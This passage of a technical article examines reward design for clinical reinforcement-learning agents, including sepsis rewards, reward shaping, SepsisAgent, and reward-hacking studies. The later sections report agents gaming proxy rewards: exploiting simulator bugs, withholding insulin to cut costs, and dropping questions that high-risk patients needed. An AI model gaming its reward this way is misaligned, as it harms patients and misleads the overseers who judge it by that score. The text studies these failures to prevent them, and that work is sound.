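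Comparing simulated patients with non-randomised groups is a much weaker test. *Organ-Agents* (2025), which uses language models to predict vital signs and laboratory values, simulated delayed fluids for sepsis patients who had received them within an hour, and early fluids for those who had waited three to six hours. It then compared the simulated patients with the real ones and concluded that the simulator handles alternative treatments well. But doctors chose who got fluids early, and they probably treated the sickest patients first. A simulator that learned this confounding could match the real groups very closely.

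Rare actions need a separate test because an agent will seek them out. The designer can rank treatments by how many patients received them, run a policy that always picks the rarest, and see whether simulated survival goes up. Testing a policy that picks treatments at random is also useful. The PyPI page for the ICU-Sepsis software lists average returns of 0.78 for doctors' choices, 0.78 for random doses and 0.88 for the best possible policy. The average return is the share of patients who survive, so random dosing saves as many patients in this simulator as the doctors' choices do. Few doctors would believe that of a real ward, and it makes the best policy's ten-point gain hard to trust.

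## Combining several outcomes into one reward

A simulated patient may have a lactate reading every four hours, a kidney injury on day 3 and a death on day 20, but training requires a single number. Much of the difficulty is timing, because survival is known only at the end, after many decisions. In the intensive-care records used for SepsisAgent, the average patient has nearly 12 four-hour steps, so a reward for survival alone gives the agent one result for judging about 12 choices of fluid and 12 of vasopressor.

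A terminal reward comes only at the end of an episode. *Challenges for Reinforcement Learning in Healthcare* (2021) describes such yes-or-no rewards as simpler and less prone to misspecification, but notes that they require more data to learn from and make estimates of a policy's value noisier. Intermediate rewards come at each step, for changes in the patient's measurements. They give feedback within hours but have the problems of surrogate outcomes.

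More frequent rewards don't always produce better agents. *Learning to Compress Time-to-Control* (2026) compared rewards for managing chronic disease. In type 2 diabetes, a standard algorithm with a tiered reward scored 16% on the study's measure of disease control, compared with 27% for the clinicians whose decisions it learned from. The best results came from rewarding only the final event, but that version also weighted the records by the clinicians' capability, so the reward alone may not explain the results.

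### The SOFA and lactate reward

One sepsis reward has turned up in project after project. Aniruddh Raghu and colleagues introduced it in *Deep Reinforcement Learning for Sepsis Treatment* (2017). The agent gets 15 points if the patient survives intensive care and loses 15 if not. At every earlier step it gets

$$r = C_0\,\mathbb{1}[S' = S \text{ and } S' > 0] + C_1\,(S' - S) + C_2 \tanh(L' - L)$$

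Here $S$ and $L$ are the SOFA score and lactate before the step, and $S'$ and $L'$ are their values after it. The first term applies only when SOFA stays the same and is above zero. *Reward Design for Justifiable Sequential Decision-Making* (2024) gives the coefficients as $C_0 = -0.025$, $C_1 = -0.125$ and $C_2 = -2$, so the agent loses points when organ failure persists or when either measurement rises. The tanh function maps any change to a value between −1 and 1, which caps the lactate term at 2 points per step. Raghu and colleagues used it because the largest lactate changes were far bigger than the average one.

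Suppose SOFA falls from 8 to 6 in one step and lactate falls from 4 to 3:

$$r = 0 + (-0.125)(-2) + (-2)\tanh(-1) = 0 + 0.25 + 1.52 = 1.77$$

Lactate supplies 86% of the total, so this is mainly a reward for lactate, with a smaller contribution from organ function. SOFA would have to fall by 12 points, half its scale, to add as much to the reward as that 1 mmol/L change in lactate.

Later projects changed the weights. *Learning Optimal Treatment Strategies for Sepsis Using Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2022) made the SOFA change count eight times as much and added a charge at every step of 0.1 for each SOFA point. Wu, Li and colleagues (2023), in *A value-based deep reinforcement learning model with human expertise*, dropped lactate. Their agent, WD3QNE, comes from a different group than SepsisAgent. The same step earns different amounts under each:

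| Reward | From SOFA | From lactate | Total | Survival or death |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Raghu and colleagues, 2017 | 0.25 | 1.52 | 1.77 | ±15 |
| *Learning Optimal Treatment Strategies*, 2022 | 1.20 | 1.52 | 2.72 | ±25 |
| WD3QNE, 2023 | 1.20 | 0 | 1.20 | ±24 |

Under the 2022 penalty, an agent can score higher when a patient dies sooner. If a patient with a SOFA score of 12 will die whatever the agent does, each further step of life subtracts 1.2 points. The total penalty over a given period also depends on how long each step is. *A Unified Benchmark for Dynamic Medical Treatment Reinforcement Learning* avoids this second problem by defining its reward per unit of time.

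### Potential-based shaping

Andrew Ng, Daishi Harada and Stuart Russell proved in 1999 that one form of intermediate reward never changes which policy is best. The designer gives each state $s$ a number $\Phi(s)$, called its potential, which might be minus the SOFA score. Moving from $s$ to $s'$ then earns an extra

$$F = \gamma\,\Phi(s') - \Phi(s)$$

where $\gamma$ is the discount factor. Over an episode of $T$ steps, the extra rewards add up to

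$$\sum_{t=0}^{T-1} \gamma^t\big[\gamma\,\Phi(s_{t+1}) - \Phi(s_t)\big] = \gamma^T\Phi(s_T) - \Phi(s_0)$$

Every potential between the first and the last appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign, so these terms cancel. If the designer sets the potential to zero at the end of the episode, only $-\Phi(s_0)$ remains. This term depends only on the patient's condition before the agent acts, so every policy gets the same bonus and their ranking doesn't change.

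Take $\gamma = 1$ and $\Phi$ equal to minus the SOFA score:

| | First step | Second step | Last step | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Survivor, SOFA 8, 6, 3 | +2 | +3 | +3 | 8 |
| Patient who dies, SOFA 8, 10, 14 | −2 | −4 | +14 | 8 |

The 14 points the agent receives when the patient dies only return the 6 it lost earlier and the initial 8, so they don't reward death. *Improving the Effectiveness of Potential-Based Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* (2025) explains that if the final potential isn't set to zero, the leftover potential biases the total and can change which policy is best. Here, without the final points, the agent would receive 5 for the survivor and −6 for the other patient, so the SOFA score would add 11 points to the gap between them, on top of the reward for survival.

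Shaping helps Q-learning by providing useful feedback early, but it has no effect on GRPO when the algorithm scores whole runs. All the runs in a group start from the same patient, so shaping adds the same 8 points to each score, and subtracting the group's average removes them. An intermediate reward can influence this kind of training only by changing the agent's objective.

Most clinical rewards don't meet the theorem's conditions. *Challenges for Reinforcement Learning in Healthcare* points out that Raghu's reward doesn't, and the lactate term shows why this matters. Suppose lactate jumps from 2 to 6 in one step, then falls by 1 in each of the next four. The agent loses 2 points for the jump but gains 1.52 for each fall, or 6.1 in total. It ends up about 4 points ahead even though the patient's lactate is back where it started. With true shaping, a loop like this can't raise the total,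 although *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) notes that individual steps in the loop can still earn points.

WD3QNE's reward has no tanh, but it still breaks the conditions because it gives credit for SOFA changes without offsetting that credit at the end. A bonus for keeping blood pressure in a range, like EZ-Vent's, and a penalty for each unit of a drug also break the conditions. These terms aren't necessarily mistakes. Someone who thinks two days in shock are bad in themselves should penalize them. But the penalty is then part of the goal and needs the same justification as any other outcome.

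*Pruning the Way to Reliable Policies* (2023) keeps the two apart in another way. Its method uses changes in SOFA and lactate to rule out treatments that look poor, then trains on survival to choose among the rest. Nobody has to decide how much weight to give these measurements relative to survival, but a misleading measurement can still rule out the best treatment.

### SepsisAgent's reward and training

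SepsisAgent, which Wu and colleagues published in May 2026, uses Raghu's step reward with the same coefficients. They trained it on a simulated patient fitted to 20,092 intensive-care stays, each covering up to 24 hours before the onset of sepsis and 48 hours after. About a third of the patients died within 90 days. The simulated patient is a recurrent neural network, which keeps a running summary of the patient's history. Every four hours, it takes in 42 variables and predicts their next values for each dose. A second part of the network uses 48 hours of care to estimate the risk of death.

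Given a random pair of patients, one who died and one who lived, the model assigns the higher risk to the one who died about 80% of the time. For predicting who will be on a ventilator, the figure is 94%. Its average error in predicting the next measurements is 0.316 on a standardised scale. This error is hard to judge without a baseline, because many measurements barely change in four hours and a forecast of no change would often be close.

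A worked example in the paper's appendix is less reassuring. A 76-year-old man has a MAP of 70 and isn't in shock. The agent asks the simulator about three amounts of fluid, with no vasopressor:

| | Lactate (mmol/L) | Platelets (thousand/µL) | Urine over 4 hours (mL) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Now | 2.6 | 151 | 600 |
| After a low amount | 2.3 | 59 | 56 |
| After a medium amount | 2.8 | 220 | 1,719 |
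| After a very high amount | 1.3 | 181 | 679 |

The agent picks the very high amount and gives lactate as its first reason. But a little fluid doesn't destroy more than half of someone's platelets, and the jumps in the predictions look like noise. The man's next simulated results include a liver enzyme level of −10.7, which is impossible. A fall in lactate from 2.6 to 1.3 adds 1.7 points to the reward, about seven times as much as a two-point fall in SOFA, so noise of this size can easily change which run scores best.

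The full reward has three parts:

$$R = R_{\text{outcome}} + \sum_t r_t - \text{guideline penalty}$$

The agent receives 15 points if the patient survives and −15 if the patient dies. The term $r_t$ is Raghu's step reward. The agent loses 10 points for violating the sepsis guidelines and 5 if it keeps consulting the simulator and never finishes. Since survival and death are 30 points apart, the agent increases its expected reward by breaking a guideline if doing so raises the chance of survival by more than about 33 percentage points. *The Evidence Ladder for Reinforcement Learning in Healthcare* (2026) warns against expressing hard clinical exclusions only as large penalties, because an agent can trade them away.

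Finally, the program divides the total by 10 and limits it to between −2 and 2, which is ±20 on the original scale. The limit changes the weights at the extremes. A violation lowers the total by 10 points if the patient lives, but by only 5 if the patient dies and the measurements haven't changed, because the total then reaches the limit of −20.

Training started from Qwen3-4B-Instruct, a small general-purpose language model, and had three stages. In the first, the model studied about 100,000 examples of predicting death, predicting the need for vasopressors and choosing a dose, with explanations that GPT-4.1 had written. In the second, it imitated about 1,000 examples of consulting the simulator and then settling on the dose the real doctor gave. The third stage was GRPO on about 3,000 cases, using the reward above. Wu and colleagues scored the model after each stage with three estimates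 of how well its patients would do, all based on old records:

| Policy | Doubly robust | WIS | WPDIS | Guideline agreement | Extreme doses |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recorded clinicians | 5.06 | 5.27 | 10.82 | 94.8% | 0.54% |
| Untrained model | 7.79 | 7.34 | 18.76 | 78.0% | 2.75% |
| After stage 1 | 9.21 | 7.17 | 19.56 | 88.0% | 1.09% |
| After stage 2 | 8.99 | 6.81 | 19.61 | 96.9% | 0.51% |
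| After stage 3 (SepsisAgent) | 10.01 | 11.14 | 23.40 | 98.0% | 0.22% |
| WD3QNE | 8.72 | 12.07 | 23.20 | 87.6% | 2.60% |

Reinforcement learning improved all three estimates but contributed little to the rise in guideline agreement. Nearly all of that rise came from imitation in the first two stages, before training included the penalty.

SepsisAgent doesn't lead on every measure, as WD3QNE scores higher on WIS (12.07 against 11.14). On 2,862 cases from an older database, the results reverse, with SepsisAgent ahead on WIS (11.50 against 9.16) and WD3QNE ahead on WPDIS (18.67 against 16.22).

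The estimates are doubtful. The untrained model scores 7.79 against the clinicians' 5.06, even though it gives extreme doses five times as often. If survival scores +15 and death −15 here, as in training, a group with 67% survival would average about 5.1, close to the clinicians' score. On that scale, 7.79 would mean 76% survival, so a small language model with no special training in sepsis would be cutting deaths from 33% to 24%, which is very hard to believe. The clinicians' outcomes are on record, so their score should hardly depend on the method, yet it comes out as 5.06, 5.27 or 10.82.

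A review of 241 episodes by four people trained in emergency medicine provides better evidence. The reviewers confirmed overdosing in 7% to 10% of episodes when untrained language models used the simulator, typically because the model dosed for a quick recovery in blood pressure. They confirmed overdosing in two episodes with SepsisAgent.

### Leaving survival out of the reward

Xu, Habib and colleagues (2026), in *MEDR*, argue that survival should not be in the reward at all. They consider it too noisy a signal, because a robust patient may survive bad treatment and a frail one may die after good treatment. Their method, medR, uses a language model to pick the important measurements and write many candidate rewards as code. Each candidate is based on changes in a health potential, gives less weight to old measurements, and penalizes large doses.

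The program uses survival afterwards, to choose among the candidate rewards. It checks how closely each reward's total tracks survival and a stable SOFA score in past patients, whether the reward gives credit for decisions made on stale data, and whether it favours improvement at low doses. It then picks the reward that best balances these criteria.

On sepsis records from 7,501 patients, medR's policy scored −12.37, where closer to zero is better. A policy trained only on SOFA scored −13.12, one trained on a mixture of survival and measurements scored −17.73, one trained on survival alone scored −45.34, and the doctors scored −54.50. The confidence intervals for medR and the SOFA policy overlap. For dialysis, medR and survival alone scored almost the same (−34.73 and −34.95). All these scores come from a reward written by another language model, DeepSeek-R1, so they measure how well a policy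 fits that reward's criteria for good care. They don't estimate how many patients would live.

CAST exposed a weakness in selecting a reward by its correlation with survival across patients. Extra heartbeats were also correlated with death, so a reward for suppressing them could have passed this check.

The potential is also a problem, because the health part of medR's total depends only on the patient's first and last states, as the sum given earlier shows. Two patients who start in the same condition and finish in the same condition at the same hour get the same total from the health part, even if one spent two days in shock. This conflicts with Xu and colleagues' claim that making the potential fade over time forces the agent to stabilise patients early. If the potential faded all the way to zero, the health part would be the same for every policy. Only the penalty for treatment would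 then differ, so the best policy would be to give no treatment.

Luck is a stronger argument against counting deaths in the reward when the outcomes come from hospital records than when they come from simulation. A record shows only one course of care for each patient, while a simulator can run the same patient hundreds of times, so luck averages out. The simulator may still predict deaths incorrectly, which is a good reason to check its predictions but not to leave deaths out of the reward.

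### Learning the reward from doctors' notes

A discharge summary is a doctor's account of a hospital stay, and it covers things that SOFA and lactate don't measure, such as complications and how fully the patient recovered. Tan, Chan and colleagues (2026) turned these summaries into a reward in *Learning Preference-Based Objectives from Clinical Narratives for Dynamic Sepsis Treatment*. They used a language model to grade each stay from 1 to 5 based on its summary. Grades 1 and 2 are for patients who died, and grades 3 to 5 are for survivors, with higher grades for better recoveries. Three clinicians also graded 150 of the summaries, and the model's grades matched theirs about as closely as the clinicians' grades matched each other (a kappa of 0.91 against 0.92, where 1 is perfect agreement).

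A neural network then learned a reward for each step, such that stays with higher grades get higher totals. If $R_i$ and $R_j$ are the totals for two stays, it models the chance that the first is the better one as

$$P(i \text{ better than } j) = \frac{e^{R_i}}{e^{R_i} + e^{R_j}}$$

A 2-point lead means an 88% chance. Training gives more weight to pairs with very different grades and to summaries more relevant to treating sepsis.

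Across patients, this reward correlated more strongly with days alive without organ support than the SOFA and lactate reward did (0.48 against 0.30), but slightly less strongly with death (−0.57 against −0.63). The further doctors' doses were from those recommended by the policy trained on this reward, the fewer days their patients spent free of organ support. This link was stronger than for policies trained on the other rewards. The link with deaths was almost the same for this policy as for those trained on survival or on SOFA and lactate.

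This evidence is weak because doctors treat mild cases lightly, so a policy that recommends light treatment will agree with them mostly about patients who were going to do well. Tan and colleagues adjust for how ill patients were at the start but not for what happened later, and they describe the results as associations. An agent could also earn more by prolonging a death, because grade 1 is a death after rapid or possibly preventable decline and grade 2 is a death after a long, largely irreversible one.

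### Rewarding good questions

In a consultation the timing problem takes another form, since the agent must learn which questions were worth asking. Murphy and Saenz tested this in November 2026 with their three synthetic tasks. Each question costs 0.03 points, so an action worth 0.90 after three questions scores 0.81. One version of the agent trained on that score alone. Another also earned credit, during training only, for reducing uncertainty about the patient's hidden condition:

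$$R_{\text{train}} = \text{score} + \lambda \times \text{total reduction in uncertainty}$$

On the diagnostic task, with three training runs of each version, the results were:

| | Average score | Moderate-risk cases solved | Questions asked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 0.251 | 26% | 2.5 |
| Trained on the score alone | 0.285 | 38% | 1.8 |
| Trained with credit for questions | 0.313 | 67% | 2.1 |

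A case counts as solved if at least one of 12 attempts comes within 0.03 of the best possible score. The best possible strategy asks roughly 3.9 questions, so both trained versions stop too soon. The difference in average score is about as large as the variation between training runs, so it could be due to chance. The gain in moderate-risk cases is more convincing.

The size of $\lambda$ matters a great deal. In the dose-adjustment task, a useful question removes about 0.33 units of uncertainty, so the credit covers its cost once $\lambda$ reaches about 0.09. Murphy and Saenz tried several values:

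| $\lambda$ | Questions asked | Average score |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.4 | −0.012 |
| 0.03 | 1.2 | −0.010 |
| 0.1 | 2.7 | −0.036 |
| 0.2 | 4.1 | −0.091 |

The agent scored lower with a credit of 0.1 than with no credit, although 0.1 seemed right given that the best strategy asks about 2.8 questions. Questions have little effect on the best dose score in this task. At a credit of 0.2, the agent gains net reward from every informative question, even when the answer could not change the treatment.

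Credit for questions didn't protect high-risk patients either. In the refill task, Murphy and Saenz first trained the agent on examples of careful questioning. Training on the score alone then raised its average score from 0.318 to 0.431 but cut its score on high-risk cases from 0.195 to 0.032. When the reward also included credit for questions, the high-risk score still fell, to 0.043. There were only seven high-risk cases and one training run of each version, but the drop is worrying because the agent raised its average by dropping questions that the rare high-risk patients needed.

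### Setting the weights

Weights are judgments about how bad one outcome is compared with another, so engineers shouldn't set them alone. Clinicians and patients can help choose them if they are asked about patients rather than coefficients. For the second antibiotic in CAMERA2, a designer could ask how many lingering bloodstream infections are as bad as one kidney injury. If the answers range from 0.4 to 0.8, and clearing an infection adds 10 points to the reward, a kidney injury should subtract 4 to 8 points. The designer should record the whole range before training, not just the average.

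The next step is to add up the rewards over complete episodes, because coefficients can mislead, as Raghu's do. In the three-step septic shock example at the start, lactate fell from 4.6 to 2.5. Raghu's lactate term would give 3.6 points for that, compared with a difference of 30 between survival and death. A patient who improved this way and then died would still score about −11, which is probably what most people would want.

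The designer then varies the weights. *MedCaseAgent* (2026), about an agent that writes reports on rare diseases, describes a controlled comparison in which the same starting model was retrained with three other sets of weights, while the data, training budget and tests stayed the same. *CAREAgent* (2026) reports a similar comparison for an agent that writes clinical orders. Weighting format, reasoning and answer at 1:3:6 beat equal weights by 1.0 to 4.0 points on three test sets. Both projects could choose the best weights because they had a score that was independent of the reward. A treatment agent has no answer key, and its reward can't be used to compare sets of weights, because changing the weights changes what a point means. The designer has to compare deaths, kidney injuries and doses directly.

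Each setting of the reward weights needs several training runs with different random seeds. *Is deep reinforcement learning ready for practical applications in healthcare* found that the seed could significantly change a sepsis policy, as could the reward, the inputs and the length of a step. If three weights are each halved and doubled in turn, there are seven settings including the original, or 21 runs with three seeds each.

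*Towards more efficient and robust evaluation of sepsis treatment* reports policies trained under seven reward definitions, with estimated mortality between 11.3% and 17.2%, against 14.5% for clinicians. The reward that did worst on its own gave the best result when combined with another that had done no better than the clinicians. Publishing only the 11.3% would hide how much the results depend on the choice of reward. *The Evidence Ladder for Reinforcement Learning in Healthcare* argues that when a slightly different reward leads to a very different policy, the researchers have found a flaw in how they defined the goal, and they can't call any of the policies the best.

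CAMERA2 has this problem because the decision about the second antibiotic changes when the penalty for a kidney injury crosses about 5.3 points, which is within the range of 4 to 8. Neither more training nor a better simulator will settle this. The agent can act on decisions that stay the same across the whole range, but it should leave this one to the doctor and the patient.

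## How a simulated score rises while the patient does worse

Choosing the weights carefully doesn't guarantee that a higher reward means healthier patients. Sometimes the reward measures the wrong thing, as when a blood pressure target favours the drug 546C88 even though it increased deaths. In other cases the reward is sensible but the simulated patient responds wrongly, as in GYMIC, where rare treatments appeared to cure patients.

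Designers need to know which fault they have, because the remedies differ. More patient records might correct GYMIC, but they would not make blood pressure a good measure of blood flow.

Two checks on a finished policy can help tell the faults apart. The designer scores the policy's simulated episodes on the outcome that matters, such as survival, and then runs the same policy in a second simulator that other people built from other data. Suppose two agents have each trained on the share of time that MAP is at least 65 (the figures are invented):

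| | Starting policy | Agent A | Agent B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time at or above 65, training simulator | 70% | 90% | 90% |
| Survival, training simulator | 75% | 70% | 85% |
| Time at or above 65, second simulator | 70% | 89% | 66% |
| Survival, second simulator | 75% | 69% | 72% |

In both simulators, Agent A raises blood pressure but more of its patients die, so the problem is its reward. Agent B raises blood pressure and reduces deaths compared with the starting policy in the simulator it trained in, but does worse than that policy on both measures in the other simulator. It is probably exploiting an error in the training simulator.

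Neither check is conclusive. If the training simulator computes the risk of death from blood pressure alone, survival among agent A's patients will seem to improve along with its reward. Two simulators built from the same hospital records can also share confounding, so a gain that appears in both may still be false.

### Three faults in a reward

A proxy reward is one that stands in for the goal the designer cares about, and the score on that goal is the true reward. Reward hacking means raising the proxy while the true reward falls. Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt (2022), in *The Effects of Reward Misspecification*, sorted the faults in a proxy into three kinds, using simulated traffic as their main example:

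| Fault | In traffic | In medicine |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong weights | The penalty for changing lanes is too small | The penalty for a kidney injury is so small that the agent always adds the second antibiotic |
| Wrong stand-in for the concept | Average speed replaces commuting time | Blood pressure replaces blood flow to the organs |
| Too narrow a scope | The reward counts speed only near a junction | The reward counts cures at discharge, so relapses at home cost nothing |

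A reward can cover too few people as well as too short a time. For example, a reward for curing a patient's infection can leave out the spread of resistant bacteria to other people.

The speed example shows that a reasonable proxy can produce harmful behaviour. The agent controlled a car joining a motorway, and the proxy was average traffic speed. Small neural networks learned to merge, which slowed the other traffic slightly. Larger networks learned to park the car on the slip road. Average speed rose because the many cars on the motorway no longer had to brake, but people on the slip road were stuck there and couldn't get to work.

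Pan and colleagues tested nine faulty rewards across four tasks (traffic, blood glucose, COVID response and an arcade game). The true reward fell in five cases. It fell with one of the four rewards that had wrong weights, three of the four that used a wrong stand-in for the goal, and the only one that had too narrow a scope. Nine cases are too few to rank the faults, but they suggest that designers should decide what to measure before they fine-tune the weights.

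The arcade game also had the other kind of error, one in the simulator. The proxy rewarded the agent for keeping a plane in the air while shooting as little as possible. Some agents found a bug that held the plane still at the start of the level while the game clock kept running, which earned them a high score. A treatment agent could exploit a patient simulator in the same way if some odd combination of drugs stopped the simulated disease from progressing.

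More capable agents tended to do worse on the true reward. Pan and colleagues varied the size of the agents' networks by a factor of 100 to 10,000, and the larger ones generally earned more proxy reward and less true reward. Finer control of the car's acceleration also lowered the true reward, as did more frequent COVID testing, which gave the agent better information. In the arcade game, longer training raised the true reward at first and then lowered it.

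In four of the nine cases, the true reward dropped suddenly once the network passed a certain size. These networks were tiny by current standards, so the exact sizes mean little now. But a designer who tests a reward on a small model to save money can't assume it will stay safe with a large one.

### Two glucose experiments with opposite goals

Pan and colleagues' glucose task uses an extension of the UVA/Padova simulator. Every five minutes, the agent sees the last four hours of glucose readings and insulin doses and chooses the next dose. The proxy measures health risk, reflecting the chance of severely low glucose. The true goal is to keep costs down for a patient who can't afford the safest treatment. In the task, each emergency visit caused by low glucose costs $1,350 and each unit of insulin costs $0.32.

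Larger networks reduced the risk of lows but used more insulin, and the extra insulin cost more than the avoided visits saved. At those prices, one visit costs as much as about 4,200 units of insulin, or three months' supply for someone who uses 45 units a day. The true reward therefore fell gradually as the networks grew. Most doctors would still say these patients did better. The experiment shows that an agent can improve on a proxy while doing worse on the stated goal, but the harm was to the patient's finances.

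*Correlated Proxies* (Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan, 2024) swaps the two goals, so that the true reward measures the patient's health and the proxy favours spending less on insulin. The starting policy imitates a standard insulin controller, which sets the dose based on how far glucose is from its target, how long it has been off target and how fast it is changing.

The starting policy had a true reward of −72.6 thousand, where closer to zero is healthier. After training on the proxy alone, the true reward was −599.0 thousand, about eight times as far from zero, presumably because the agent saved money by giving too little insulin. An agent trained directly on the true goal reached −43.4 thousand. The same simulator computed both the proxy and the patient's health, so the problem here was the choice of reward rather than the simulator.

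### When a reward counts as a proxy

It's surprisingly hard to say what makes a proxy reasonable. Paying an agent to push glucose up would also harm patients, but nobody would call that a good reward that went wrong. Laidlaw and colleagues require the proxy to be correlated with the true reward under the starting policy. Write $P$ and $T$ for the proxy and true rewards at one step, with averages $\bar P$ and $\bar T$ and standard deviations $\sigma_P$ and $\sigma_T$ over the starting policy's steps. The correlation is

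$$r = \text{average of } \frac{P - \bar P}{\sigma_P} \times \frac{T - \bar T}{\sigma_T}$$

and any reward with $r$ above zero counts as a proxy. Reward hacking then has a precise meaning: an agent trained on the proxy ends up with a lower true reward than the starting policy. A disappointing agent that still beats the starting policy has not hacked its reward.

Insulin cost meets the definition, probably because a sensible controller gives a lot of insulin mainly when glucose is high. Insulin costs therefore tend to be high when the patient is unhealthy. This correlation no longer holds once an agent cuts costs by withholding insulin from a patient whose glucose is high.

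The definition is easy to meet because it requires only a correlation across moments of care under current treatment. Extra heartbeats were similarly correlated with death before CAST. Pan and colleagues found reward hacking even where the two rewards had a strong positive correlation. They also found that the correlation was weaker among the situations a trained agent reached than among those it met early in training, so a correlation measured before training can overstate how closely the rewards will agree afterward.

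Whether an agent passes also depends on the starting policy it is compared with. If that policy doses at random, a dangerous agent can still pass. Comparing the agent with current good care is more useful.

### How much real improvement a proxy can guarantee

Laidlaw and colleagues proved that if the agent doesn't stray too far from the starting policy, a gain in the proxy guarantees some gain in the true reward. Let $g$ be the proxy gain, measured in standard deviations of the proxy under the starting policy. Then

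$$\text{true gain} \ge \frac{1}{r}\Big(g - \sqrt{(1 - r^2)\,D}\Big)$$

where the true gain is in standard deviations of the true reward. $D$ is the chi-squared divergence, which measures how differently the two policies divide their time among combinations of patient state and action:

$$D = \sum \frac{(\text{new share} - \text{old share})^2}{\text{old share}}$$

Suppose a patient has only two states, low glucose and not low, and glucose is low 10% of the time under the starting policy and 40% under the new one. The divergence is 0.3²/0.1 + 0.3²/0.9 = 1. If the new share were 55%, the divergence would be 2.25. Because each squared difference is divided by the old share, a shift toward states that were rare under the starting policy raises the divergence sharply.

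The proof splits the proxy into a part proportional to the true reward and a leftover uncorrelated with it. When the proxy and the true reward are both measured in standard deviations, the first part is $r$ times the true reward, and the leftover has a standard deviation of $\sqrt{1 - r^2}$. A policy at divergence $D$ can shift the average of any quantity by at most $\sqrt{D}$ standard deviations. The leftover can add at most $\sqrt{(1 - r^2)D}$ to the proxy's average, so any gain beyond that must come from an improvement in the true reward.

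If the correlation is 0.8 and the proxy gain is 1.5, the divergence must be at least 1.5² = 2.25, because the proxy obeys the same limit on shifts. At that divergence, the guaranteed true gain is (1.5 − 0.6 × 1.5)/0.8 = 0.75. It falls to 0.375 at a divergence of 4 and to zero at 6.25. At 9 the formula gives −0.375, so patients might be worse off than under the starting policy, though they might also be much better off.

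The guarantee holds only while the divergence is below $g^2/(1 - r^2)$, so a weaker correlation lowers the limit. With a correlation of 0.4 and the same proxy gain, the limit is about 2.7, only slightly above the minimum of 2.25.

The bound doesn't apply if the agent does anything that the starting policy never does, such as prescribing a new drug. It also covers only simulated patients, because every quantity in it comes from the simulator. An agent that exploits an error in the simulator could therefore still satisfy the bound.

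The bound leads directly to a training method. The agent maximises the proxy minus a penalty for divergence:

$$\text{average proxy reward} - \lambda \sqrt{D}, \qquad \lambda = \sigma_P \sqrt{1 - r^2}$$

This kind of penalty is called regularization. It must be fairly strong even for a good proxy, since $\lambda$ is 0.6 standard deviations at a correlation of 0.8 and still 0.44 at 0.9.

### Limiting patient states instead of actions

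Developers more often penalize changes in the agent's actions, which are easy to measure because the policy gives the probability of each one. But small changes in action can add up to a large change in the patient. Suppose that at each five-minute step, the starting policy has a 0.1% chance of switching an insulin pump off for the rest of the day, and a new policy has a 0.2% chance. The two policies are almost identical at any single step, but over the 288 steps in a day, the share of patients whose pump is switched off rises from 25% to 44%.

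Laidlaw and colleagues used an example with this structure to prove that penalizing differences in actions alone isn't guaranteed to prevent reward hacking. For any standard measure of these differences, however it is scaled, there is a case where the penalized score rises and the true reward falls. They also show a glucose-control policy that usually gives only slightly less insulin than the starting policy at each step, yet leaves glucose far outside the healthy range.

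Patient states are harder to compare because nobody has a formula for how often a policy reaches each one. Laidlaw and colleagues train a second neural network to classify which of the two policies produced a given moment of care. A moment that is easy to classify is much more typical of one policy than the other, and the network's output gives an estimate of the ratio between how often each policy produces it. The program then subtracts reward for moments that are common under the new policy and rare under the old one.

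These were the true rewards in the glucose task, in thousands, for the best penalty strength of each type. Each figure is the median of five training runs.

| What the penalty limits | Chi-squared divergence | KL divergence |
|---|---|---|
| Actions | −74.8 | −73.4 |
| Patient states | −54.7 | −58.4 |
| States and actions together | −47.6 | −48.9 |

Limiting actions prevented the disaster, but the patients were no healthier than under the starting policy, which scored −72.6. Limiting both states and actions achieved about 86% of the improvement that came from training on the true goal.

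KL divergence, the usual choice for language models, made only a small difference here. It grows with the logarithm of how much more common a state has become, while chi-squared divergence grows with the ratio itself. A state that becomes 100 times as common counts for about 4.6 in KL divergence and 99 in chi-squared divergence, so chi-squared divergence is better at keeping an agent out of very unusual states.

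These results somewhat overstate how well the method would work in practice. Laidlaw and colleagues report results for the penalty strength that gave the best true reward, but a designer who could measure the true reward that easily would train on it instead.

For a language model that writes a single reply, penalizing actions and penalizing states are equivalent, because the state is just the prompt. In a consultation, the patient's replies vary and affect what comes next, so an agent could change its wording very little at each turn and still steer many more conversations away from an important symptom. Laidlaw and colleagues expect the two penalties to differ for agents that hold long conversations or use tools.

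### Training against the worst plausible goal

Many different true rewards could have the same correlation with a proxy. Laidlaw's method trains on the proxy and relies on the penalty to cover them all. In *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies*, Liu, Sun and Zheng (2026) instead train the agent against the worst of these rewards. They use a formula to find the true reward, among all those with the assumed correlation, on which the current policy would score lowest. They then train the agent to score better on that reward, and repeat the process.

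This leads to a tighter guarantee:

$$\text{true gain} \ge r g - \sqrt{(1 - r^2)(D - g^2)}$$

In the example with a correlation of 0.8 and a proxy gain of 1.5, the new formula raises the guaranteed gain from 0.75 to 1.2 at a divergence of 2.25, but only from 0.375 to 0.41 at a divergence of 4. Both guarantees reach zero at 6.25, so the new formula helps when the agent stays close to the starting policy but doesn't let the agent stray any further.

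Liu and colleagues compared the methods on the glucose task, assuming a correlation of 0.9. They report the worst case in standard deviations of the true reward.

| Policy | True reward (thousands) | Worst case |
|---|---|---|
| Starting policy | −79.7 | 0 |
| Laidlaw's method | −49.7 | −27.54 |
| Laidlaw's method, comparison network trained longer | −48.3 | −8.79 |
| Worst-case training | −48.2 | −1.71 |

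All three trained policies did about equally well on the actual goal, but their worst cases differed greatly. Nearly three quarters of the improvement in the worst case came from training the comparison network for longer, which doesn't require the new method. A designer who penalizes divergence should therefore check how accurately the program estimates it.

The method measures every possible true reward relative to its average under the starting policy, so that policy's worst case is 0 by definition. Even the best trained policy is therefore slightly worse than no training if the true goal is the least favourable one. That risk is reasonable for a large gain on the likely goal, but safety isn't guaranteed.

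The true reward depends heavily on the assumed correlation. When Liu and colleagues assumed 0.8, the reward was −33.3 thousand, better than at 0.9. It fell to −51.7 thousand at 0.7, to −95.9 thousand at 0.6, which is below the starting policy, and to −169.3 thousand at 0.1. In theory, assuming a low correlation should only make the agent cautious, since it can always score 0 in the worst case by copying the starting policy. The fall suggests that training failed to find that solution, perhaps because of errors in the estimated divergence.

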